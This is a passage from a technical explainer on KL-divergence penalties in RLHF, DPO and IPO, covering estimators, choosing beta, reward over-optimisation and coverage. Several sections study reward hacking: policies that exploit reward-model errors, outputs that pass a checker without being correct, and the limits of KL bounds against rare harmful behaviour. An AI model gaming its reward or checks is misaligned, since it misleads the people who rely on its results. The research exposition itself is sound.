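The penalty proved more useful in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so responses come from an outdated policy. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at level 10. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss and with k3 in the reward, but stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Of these two, k1 in the reward again gave better test results for Qwen2.5-7B, even though none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting.

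These results make k1 in the reward a sensible default. Shah and colleagues get it in the VeRL library by turning on KL in the reward and setting the penalty type to "kl". In OpenRLHF, it requires setting the estimator to k1 and leaving the KL loss option off. Lambert notes that open-instruct applies its penalty in the loss, so anyone copying its β of 0.05 should also check which estimator it goes with. k3 is still useful for monitoring the KL curve.

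### Clipped log-ratios

A few responses with extreme log-ratios can dominate the noise in a batch. One remedy is to clip each log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ before multiplying by β. (PPO's better-known clipping is different, since it limits the ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples, with no involvement of the reference.)

With β = 0.05, clipping the log-ratio at τ = 10 reduces the penalty on a response with a log-ratio of 40 from 2 to 0.5. The penalty is constant above τ, so clipping weakens the restraint where the policy has moved furthest from the reference model. Tang and colleagues show that larger samples reduce the noise but don't change the bias caused by clipping.

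They derive the threshold that minimises their bound on the combined error. It clips a fraction 2α of the responses, where

α = √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)),

n is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses to each, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, the rule clips the most extreme 14%. With 100,000 prompts it clips only 1.4%.

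It makes sense to clip less as the sample grows, but the percentages are probably too high because the bound allows for the worst possible distribution of log-ratios. The bound also applies to the value of the objective, and an accurate value doesn't guarantee a good gradient. Tang and colleagues call the rule a practical heuristic when the threshold comes from the same batch that it clips.

### Diffusion and flow models

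Image generators can be fine-tuned on rewards too, for example to make pictures match their prompts more closely. A diffusion model starts from random noise and produces an image in a series of denoising steps. In the usual random sampler, the network predicts a mean at each step, and the next, slightly cleaner image is a draw from a Gaussian around that mean. The steps play the same role as the tokens of a text, so the KL of the whole path is the expected sum of the KLs of the steps. If the trained model and the reference use the same noise variance σ_t² at step t, this is

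KL = E_π[ Σ_t ‖μ_t − μ_t^ref‖² / (2σ_t²) ],

where μ_t and μ_t^ref are the two predicted means, and the average runs over paths that the trained model generates.

Each step's KL has an exact formula, as in a VAE, so only the path needs sampling. If the two models' means are 0.1 apart at each of 50 steps and σ_t is 0.2, each step adds 0.125 nats, for a total of 6.25 nats. The KL between the two distributions of finished images is at most this total, and usually smaller, because different paths can lead to the same image. The gradient still has to include the effect of each step on later ones, as it does for tokens.

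The formula fails for flow-matching models, another family of image generators, when they generate without random noise. These models learn a velocity field that carries each starting point along a fixed path to an image. As the noise shrinks, the same difference in means gives a larger penalty. Halving σ_t raises the penalty from 6.25 nats to 25, and with no noise the KL between paths is infinite unless the paths coincide.

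*Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL as intractable for flow matching models and instead penalises the average squared difference between the velocity fields of the fine-tuned and reference models along the path. This penalty limits the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is roughly how far the images from one model would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The paper reports that with this method, Stable Diffusion 3's images matched their prompts better and remained varied.

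However, the theoretical guarantee is weak. It bounds the squared distance by the penalty times e^(2L), where L limits how sharply the reference's velocity changes between points. This factor is about 7 at L = 1 but about 22,000 at L = 5, so a small difference in velocity could still allow a large change in the images.

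## Choosing β in RLHF

A β that works well in one RLHF project can be far too large or too small in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward and on the reference model. Even within a project, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model. Practitioners therefore judge β by how far a run has moved from the reference and how much it has improved.

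The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, usually the reward model's output. The gold reward is the better measure that the proxy stands in for, such as human comparisons of the policy's responses with the reference's. Both normally rise early in training, but later the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called over-optimisation.

To find a good β, plot both rewards against the KL:

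1. Rescale the reward so that it has a standard deviation of 1 on the reference's responses.
2. Train at several values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, or at several target KLs, and save checkpoints along the way.
3. On prompts held out of training, measure each checkpoint's KL, proxy reward and gold reward.
4. Choose a β or a checkpoint whose KL is below the point where the gold reward starts to fall.

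The tilted reference gives a first guess for the sweep. If the rescaled reward is roughly Gaussian under the reference, the tilted reference has a KL of 1/(2β²), which is 2 nats at β = 0.5, 8 nats at 0.25 and 50 nats at 0.1. A trained policy may end up well away from these values, so they only help to centre the sweep.

The gold measure has to be independent of the proxy. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will probably share many of the proxy's mistakes, so both scores can rise while the responses get worse.

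A fixed cutoff on KL is a substitute that takes less work. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4 for a task that combined several writing styles. The search discarded every run with a final KL above 20, because higher KL had tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward. Such a cutoff catches only the kinds of failure seen in earlier runs, and it doesn't carry over to much longer or shorter texts.

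### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling gives a concrete meaning to a KL divergence in nats. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training.

Let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a given response. If there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for ordinary samples, while for the best of n its density is n·u^(n−1). The log-ratio is therefore ln n + (n−1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the KL is

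ln n − (n−1)/n.

If the reference often repeats itself or several responses tie, the true KL is lower, so in general the formula is an upper limit. (A reference with only one possible response has a best-of-n KL of zero for every n.)

| n | KL of best-of-n, at most (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

A policy 10 nats from its reference has moved about as far as picking the best of 60,000 responses would take it.

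### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the reward-KL curve carefully. Human judgements would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

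The gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they fitted the gain over the starting model with

best-of-n: d (a − b d),

reinforcement learning: d (a − b ln d).

The constants a and b (α and β in the original) depend on the method, the proxy model and its training data. With a larger b, the gold reward starts to fall at a smaller d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

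Setting the slopes to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that d, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat near its peak. A policy with half the ideal KL keeps 95% of the best possible gain, and one with twice the ideal KL keeps 92%. A coarse sweep over β is therefore good enough, and it is slightly better to err towards a lower KL, which means a larger β.

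Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked at a higher value and a larger KL. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, a KL limit found with a small policy could be used for a larger one trained against the same reward model, but two sizes are weak evidence.

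Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and it also took more KL to over-optimise, so a KL limit from one method can't be applied to the other. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. Best-of-n is therefore a cheap first test of a reward model. If the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward is still modest, the reward model needs more work before anyone pays to train a policy against it.

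The gold model was a stand-in for people and may have shared faults with its proxies, but human judges have found the same rise and fall. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from models at different distances from the reference. Quality improved at first, then deteriorated as the models overfitted the reward.

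### A penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies with no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the penalised policies reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalised policies at the same KL, but not a measurably higher gold reward. They describe the penalty's effect on the gold reward as equivalent to early stopping.

The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, since the tilted reference has the highest proxy reward of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference. But this guarantee applies only to proxy reward. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward came with no extra gold reward, so it reflected the reward model's errors.

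This suggests choosing between a penalty and early stopping on practical grounds. A single run without a penalty gives the whole curve, provided someone saves checkpoints and measures the gold reward at each. With a penalty, training tends to settle at a particular KL, so the exact stopping time matters less, but each value of β requires a separate run.

The penalty may still be useful. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size. PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows the growth of the KL even without an explicit penalty. They don't know why this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the penalty did. The gold reward also can't measure everything a penalty might protect, such as skills that the test prompts don't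 exercise or the stability of asynchronous training.

### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but they found no simple formula that fitted the effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula in which the achievable gold reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit.

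Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and it limits the gain in two ways. The first comes from the KL. For any t > 0, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

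gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Under this theory, the KL limit should grow as ln(pM), so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7 nats, and using ten times the data raises it by about 2.3 nats.

The formula predicts that the gold reward levels off, not that it falls. In the proofs, the proxy is the exact expected gold reward given the comparisons, so maximising it can't lower the expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues measured a fall, which requires a reward model with worse errors than a lack of data alone would cause.

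To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference. They applied best-of-n and the tilted reference to these pools and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy achieved. A straight line in √ln M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in all ten settings, including those where noise had reversed a third of the labels. It fitted far better than a line in M or √M, but only slightly better than a line in ln M, which fitted better for the smallest proxies with noisy labels.

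Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice about where to set the KL limit rests on the theory. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula can't be used to set a limit from scratch. It is more useful for adjusting a previously successful limit when the amount of data changes.

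The experiments involved no policy training. The tilted reference is the policy that a perfectly optimised KL penalty would produce, so the study shows that the formula holds for an ideal penalty as well as for best-of-n. It does not test whether a penalty beats early stopping in actual training, and Gao and colleagues' result remains the main evidence on that question.

### Adjusting β to hold a target KL

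Ziegler and colleagues wanted to compare runs at equal KL, so in some experiments they fixed a target and let β vary. After each batch, their controller computes the relative error and clips it,

e = clip((KL − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2),

and then updates the weight:

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e).

Apart from the clipping, this has the same form as the update that Strano and colleagues use to hold a VAE's rate at a target. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Clipping prevents one noisy estimate from destabilising the run, but it also makes the controller slow, since β needs at least 35 updates to double.

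If an adaptive controller adjusts β too slowly, the policy can move too far from the original model and then incur a large KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller and a starting β of 0.05 in which the reward began to drop midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward. A higher starting β might have avoided this, so a controller doesn't entirely remove the need to choose a starting value.

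Usefully, a KL target keeps its meaning when the reward is rescaled. But the controller adjusts β using only the KL. If the gold reward peaks at 4 nats and the target is 8, the controller will keep lowering β and push the policy past the peak. The target therefore has to be chosen from the reward-KL curve, just as a fixed β does.

According to Lambert, modern recipes that keep the KL penalty have gone back to a small fixed β. The TRL library once included Ziegler's controller, but a rewrite removed it.

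### Trying other values without retraining

Once one model has been trained, it is possible to approximate the models that other values of β would have produced. The tilted reference for a weight of β/λ is proportional to π_ref · exp(λu/β), where u is the reward. Since exp(u/β) is proportional to π_β/π_ref, this becomes

π_(β/λ) ∝ π_ref (π_β/π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) π_β^λ.

The formula no longer contains the reward, so it uses only the reference and the trained model. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and λ = 2 approximates training with half the β. In the earlier three-outcome example, the reference was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the optimum at β = 1 was about (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). Squaring each optimum probability, dividing by the matching reference probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives (0.881, 0.072, 0.048), the exact optimum at β = 0.5.

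For a language model, the rescaling would require a sum over all possible responses. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time, a method they call decoding-time realignment. At each position both models compute their logits, the scores that they convert into next-token probabilities, and the next token comes from the mixture

λ · (trained logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference logits).

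Mixing the logits only approximates the optimal policy at a different β, because the right choice of an early token depends on what could follow it. Suppose the reference begins with A or B equally often. After A, the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and after B it is always 1.434. At β = 1 the optimal policy also picks each opening half the time, so mixing its logits with the reference's leaves the split at 50:50 for every λ. But at β = 0.5 the optimal policy begins with A 61% of the time, because a smaller β puts more weight on the chance of a reward of 2.

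Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1 and used the approximation to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they also retrained the model at each of these values. Another language model judged the summaries for 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models performed similarly, even where λ was well above 1, and both sets of results showed that a β below 0.1 would have been better.

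Text degrades when λ is too large. In a task of rewriting arguments in natural prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but λ = 5 produced verbatim copying and stray fragments. A trained model's log-ratios contain errors as well as reward, and raising λ magnifies both.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the models' weights instead of their logits avoids this but gave worse results. It is probably most efficient to find a promising β by mixing logits and then retrain once at that value.

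### What a KL limit can guarantee

People often treat a KL limit as a safeguard against bad behaviour, but it offers little protection when that behaviour is rare under the reference. Suppose 0.1% of the reference's responses are harmful. The cheapest way to raise this to 50% is to multiply the probability of every harmful response by the same factor and scale down the rest. The KL is then

0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.8 nats.

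A budget of 10 nats is more than three times what this change requires. It would even allow a policy that always responds harmfully, which takes ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

| Rate under the reference | KL to reach 1% | KL to reach 10% | KL to reach 50% | KL to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in the reference adds only 3.5 nats to the KL needed to reach a rate of 50%. To guarantee that a behaviour with a reference rate of 1 in 1,000 stays below 1%, the KL limit would have to be 0.014 nats for the whole response, which would leave almost no room for useful training. Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further, because raising the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 50% on just 1% of prompts increases the average KL by less than 0.03 nats.

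These are the smallest possible KLs, and a real policy would usually use more. But they show what a KL limit alone can exclude.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a similar conclusion for training with an automatic checker. Their checker passes every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the penalised objective never falls below its starting value. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most (1 − p₀)/β nats, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this is 10 nats.

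The KL divergence between the policy and the reference limits how much the probability of a hack, an incorrect response that passes the checker, can change. The change is at most √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at a KL of 2, so the bound gives no information from there on. It also limits decreases as much as increases. The checker gives hacks and correct responses the same reward, and the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so neither the reward nor the penalty favours correct responses over hacks. Suppose 8% of the reference's responses are correct and 2% are hacks. Tilting the reference to a pass rate of 90% raises these shares to 72% and 18%.

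An actual training run can do worse than this, because an update that makes correct responses more likely may increase the probability of hacks even more. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two. The prompts contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong. After training, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers used the true correctness of a quarter of the passing responses to correct the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct. A penalty based only on the policy and the reference cannot guarantee this improvement, because it does not include information about which responses are wrong.

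### Rewards with heavy tails

Some errors in the reward could make even a very small KL limit ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as a response's true value plus an error, and ask how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, for example as 1/t³. A Gaussian is light-tailed.

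Suppose that responses from the reference policy have a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. If a new policy behaves like the reference 99% of the time and gives responses that score above 1,000 in the other 1%, its average reward rises by about 15, at a KL of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives responses that score above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average rises by the same amount at a KL of 0.0024 nats. With still higher-scoring but rarer responses, the policy can achieve any gain in average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy is almost identical to the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

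With such a reward, the penalised objective has no maximum for any positive β, because the normalising sum Z in the tilted reference is infinite. A controller with a target KL doesn't solve the problem either, because a policy can make its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the KL. The outcome of training depends on its dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both keep growing.

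"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward model's error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the average true value without limit. This can fail without independence. For example, if the true value is Gaussian and the reward model greatly overrates mediocre responses but scores very good and very bad ones accurately, the highest scores go to mediocre responses, and strong optimisation does not raise the average true value.

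Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to Gaussian, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores, and the highest they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent, which fits the observation that reward models tend to overrate particular kinds of bad response.

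Capping the reward removes the problem of infinite gains but could create a new one. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another proposal, from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan among others, is to replace the KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1.

Chi-squared penalises large increases in probability much more severely than the KL does, because it averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. Raising a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% of responses gives a chi-squared of about 249, and raising one from one in a million to 50% gives about 250,000. A chi-squared limit of 10 would hold the first behaviour to about 10% of responses and the second to about 0.3%.

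Chi-squared also limits the effect of heavy-tailed reward model error, provided the error's standard deviation under the reference, s, is finite, as it is in the 1/t³ example. The error's average under the policy can then differ from its average under the reference by at most s√χ². The two policies in that example have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 10 million, so the more extreme one incurs the larger penalty, even though its KL was smaller.

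With a chi-squared penalty, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and is zero below a threshold. The penalty still doesn't distinguish rare harmful responses from rare excellent ones, so it limits the probability of both.

The main difficulty is that the guarantee is weak at the KL values RLHF reaches. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1. Ziegler and colleagues held some of their policies near 8 nats, where chi-squared is at least 2,980 and the guarantee allows the average error to shift by 55 standard deviations. Limiting the shift to one standard deviation requires a chi-squared of at most 1, which limits the KL of a whole response to 0.69 nats, about the same as choosing the best of four samples. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few responses with huge probability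 ratios dominate the average and make the estimate very noisy.

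## DPO: a reference built into the loss

Unlike RLHF, DPO has no explicit KL penalty to estimate and generates no samples during training. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) classes it as an offline method, one that learns only from the responses already in the preference dataset. The reference affects training only through the log-ratios of those responses, so DPO takes little compute but constrains the policy to stay near the reference less firmly than RLHF does.

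### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the tilted reference π*, the optimal policy for a given reward r and weight β. Solving it for the reward, as before, gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward of a response is therefore β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The other ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two responses:

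P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 gives 90%. Because only the difference matters, substituting the reward formula for both r's cancels β log Z(x), the one quantity that can't be computed in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues then put the network under training in place of the unknown optimal policy and fit it to the human choices by maximum likelihood. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is

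L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Δ is the log-ratio gap, the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's.

Dropping Z(x) changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, because it shifts the reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, β times a log-ratio can represent any reward function up to such a shift.

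The Bradley-Terry model also gives the reward a unit, because each extra point multiplies the odds of preference by e. In DPO, each nat of gap therefore adds β to the log-odds. A reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry has the same unit until its scores are rescaled.

### The gradient

The gradient for one comparison is

∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Training moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability the current model assigns to the wrong order. At β = 0.1, it is 0.9 when the gap Δ is −22 nats, 0.5 at the start of training, and 0.1 when the gap reaches 22 nats. Pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

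The reference appears only in the gradient's weight, so it affects how strongly each comparison changes the policy but never reverses the direction of the change. In RLHF, the penalty can move the policy back towards the reference even when every reward favours moving away. In DPO, only a comparison with the opposite label can do this. If 90% of people prefer the first of two responses, nine comparisons in ten widen the gap between them and one narrows it. Their effects balance when βΔ = ln 9.

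The gradient includes a factor of β, and its coefficient at the start of training is β/2. With plain gradient descent, a larger β therefore moves the policy faster at first, although the policy settles at a smaller gap. Common optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale gradients, which cancels much of this difference in speed.

### How β sets the gap

To fit a preference of probability p, the gap must be ln(p/(1 − p))/β.

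| β | Gap for a 60% preference (nats) | Gap for 90% (nats) | Gap for 99% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 43.9 | 91.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

To give the chosen response a 90% preference probability, training has to multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 9^(1/β). This factor is 81 at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

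The gap can be much larger than the policy's KL from the reference. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference gives equally often. A gap of 22 nats makes the policy choose the better one almost every time, but its KL is only about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the maximum for any policy with this reference.

With real text, the loss is even less closely tied to the KL. If the reference gives a long response a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, raising its log-ratio by 22 nats brings it to e⁻³⁸, and the policy will still practically never generate it. Training on the comparison changes the policy's behaviour only because the network generalises to similar responses. The KL depends on that generalisation, which the loss doesn't measure.

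### What the loss leaves free

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses the probabilities 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and the data compare only the first two, with people preferring the first 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, any policy that makes the first response 81 times as likely as the second fits these data perfectly, so all such policies have the same DPO loss. One is (0.987, 0.012, 0.001), which is 0.63 nats from the reference. Another is (0.0099, 0.0001, 0.99), which is 6.8 nats away and almost always gives the third response, although nobody has judged it.

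RLHF would treat these policies differently. Its penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, so moving to the third response adds a penalty of β times 6.8 nats, and the move improves the objective only if the reward model scores that response highly. The reward model may be wrong, but its output is usually bounded. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that if the learned reward lies between −R and R, the KL of the optimal RLHF policy is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 20 nats. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, which can be arbitrarily large.

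In practice, DPO training starts at the reference policy and takes small steps, so it may not reach the worst of the policies that fit the data. But this protection comes from the training procedure, and longer training weakens it.

### Answers that always win

If everyone prefers one response to another, p is 1 and no finite gap fits the data. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β (which they call τ).

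This happens more often than real unanimity does, because most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, and a single judgement always looks unanimous. Even with three judges, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all three votes about half the time.

A finite training run never reaches an infinite gap. If plain gradient descent trains on a single pair, the gap eventually grows by about 1/β nats each time the number of steps increases 2.7-fold, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. β therefore still affects the size of the gap after a given number of steps, but a larger β only slows the gap's eventual growth and does not set a limit on it.

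Azar and colleagues argue that this problem is less severe in RLHF because its reward model tends to underfit. The ideal reward difference for a unanimous comparison is infinite, but regularisation keeps the learned difference finite, so the KL penalty can balance it. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average probability of winning against responses from the data. This number can't exceed 1, so β always has something finite to balance. The loss for one comparison becomes

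(Δ − 1/(2β))².

IPO's target gap is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5. Minimising the squared loss shrinks any gap above the target. With two responses, a reference that gives each a probability of 50%, and a unanimous preference for one of them, IPO's optimal policy picks the preferred response with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 52.5% at β = 5. DPO's optimal policy picks it 100% of the time at all three values of β.

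Azar and colleagues also trained both losses on a toy problem with three responses, comparing each pair once. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β rose. These experiments confirm the algebra but are weak evidence about language models, where training on one prompt also changes the network's responses to others.

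A β from DPO doesn't carry over to IPO. For a 90% preference at β = 0.1, the loss-minimising gap is 4 nats under IPO and 22 under DPO. There are also two versions of IPO. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss as (βΔ − 1)², which has a target of 1/β, twice that of Azar and colleagues. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses β for the inverse of the KL weight, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

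IPO's optimum also depends on which responses serve as opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* notes that the formula separates this choice from the reference. Suppose response A beats weak answers 90% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time, while B beats both 60% of the time. If 80% of the opponents are weak, A's average win rate is 80% and B's is 60%, so at β = 0.1 tilting favours A by 2 nats. If 80% are strong and the reference is unchanged, A's average falls to 50%, and tilting favours B by 1 nat. This reversal couldn't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because the response with the higher reward has the better chance against every opponent.

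### Why the chosen response can become less likely

During DPO training, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, an effect known as likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference model. Log-ratios of +5 and −17 give the same loss as −10 and −32, since the gap is 22 nats in both cases.

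Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain part of the fall. The reference has usually been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, so these resemble samples from the reference. For such samples, the average log-ratio is

E_π_ref[log π − log π_ref] = −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the policy moves. Some fall in the chosen responses is therefore unavoidable. When these researchers plotted win rates against the size of the fall, the win rates first rose and then declined. A moderate fall accompanied improvement and a large one accompanied damage.

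Probability lost by the compared responses goes to others, and which ones depends on how the network generalises. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the first and the third. Suppose the reference gives each a probability of one third, and the second is chosen over the first in the data. A model that is linear in these features can raise the second response relative to the first only by raising the third even more. With a gap of 2 nats between the first two, the probabilities become about 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867, so the chosen response falls from 33% to 12%.

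This helps if the third response is better, for example because the line represents politeness and people want more of it. The same extrapolation is harmful if the line represents length and people wanted a slightly longer answer but not an essay. The log-probabilities of the dataset pairs look identical in both cases, so one has to read what the model now writes to tell them apart.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three branches at each step. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on one comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, all moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The results varied considerably between runs, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well. IPO's fixed gap therefore solves the problem of unanimous preferences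 but does not prevent probability from moving to unseen responses.

### Coverage, and two repairs

Song and colleagues turn this into a theorem about coverage, which is how well the reference's responses represent those that a trained policy might give. To guarantee a good policy, DPO needs global coverage, which means that there is some finite C such that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. RLHF needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that limit.

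The counterexample has a third response that the reference never gives. A policy can assign the first two responses probabilities that are too low by the same small factor, and put the leftover 1% on the third. Its implicit reward is then almost exactly right on everything the reference generates, but its KL from the reference is infinite. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the KL is usually finite. If the reference gives the stray responses a total probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, putting 1% on them adds about 2 nats to the KL. The theorem shows that such policies can have a low loss, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

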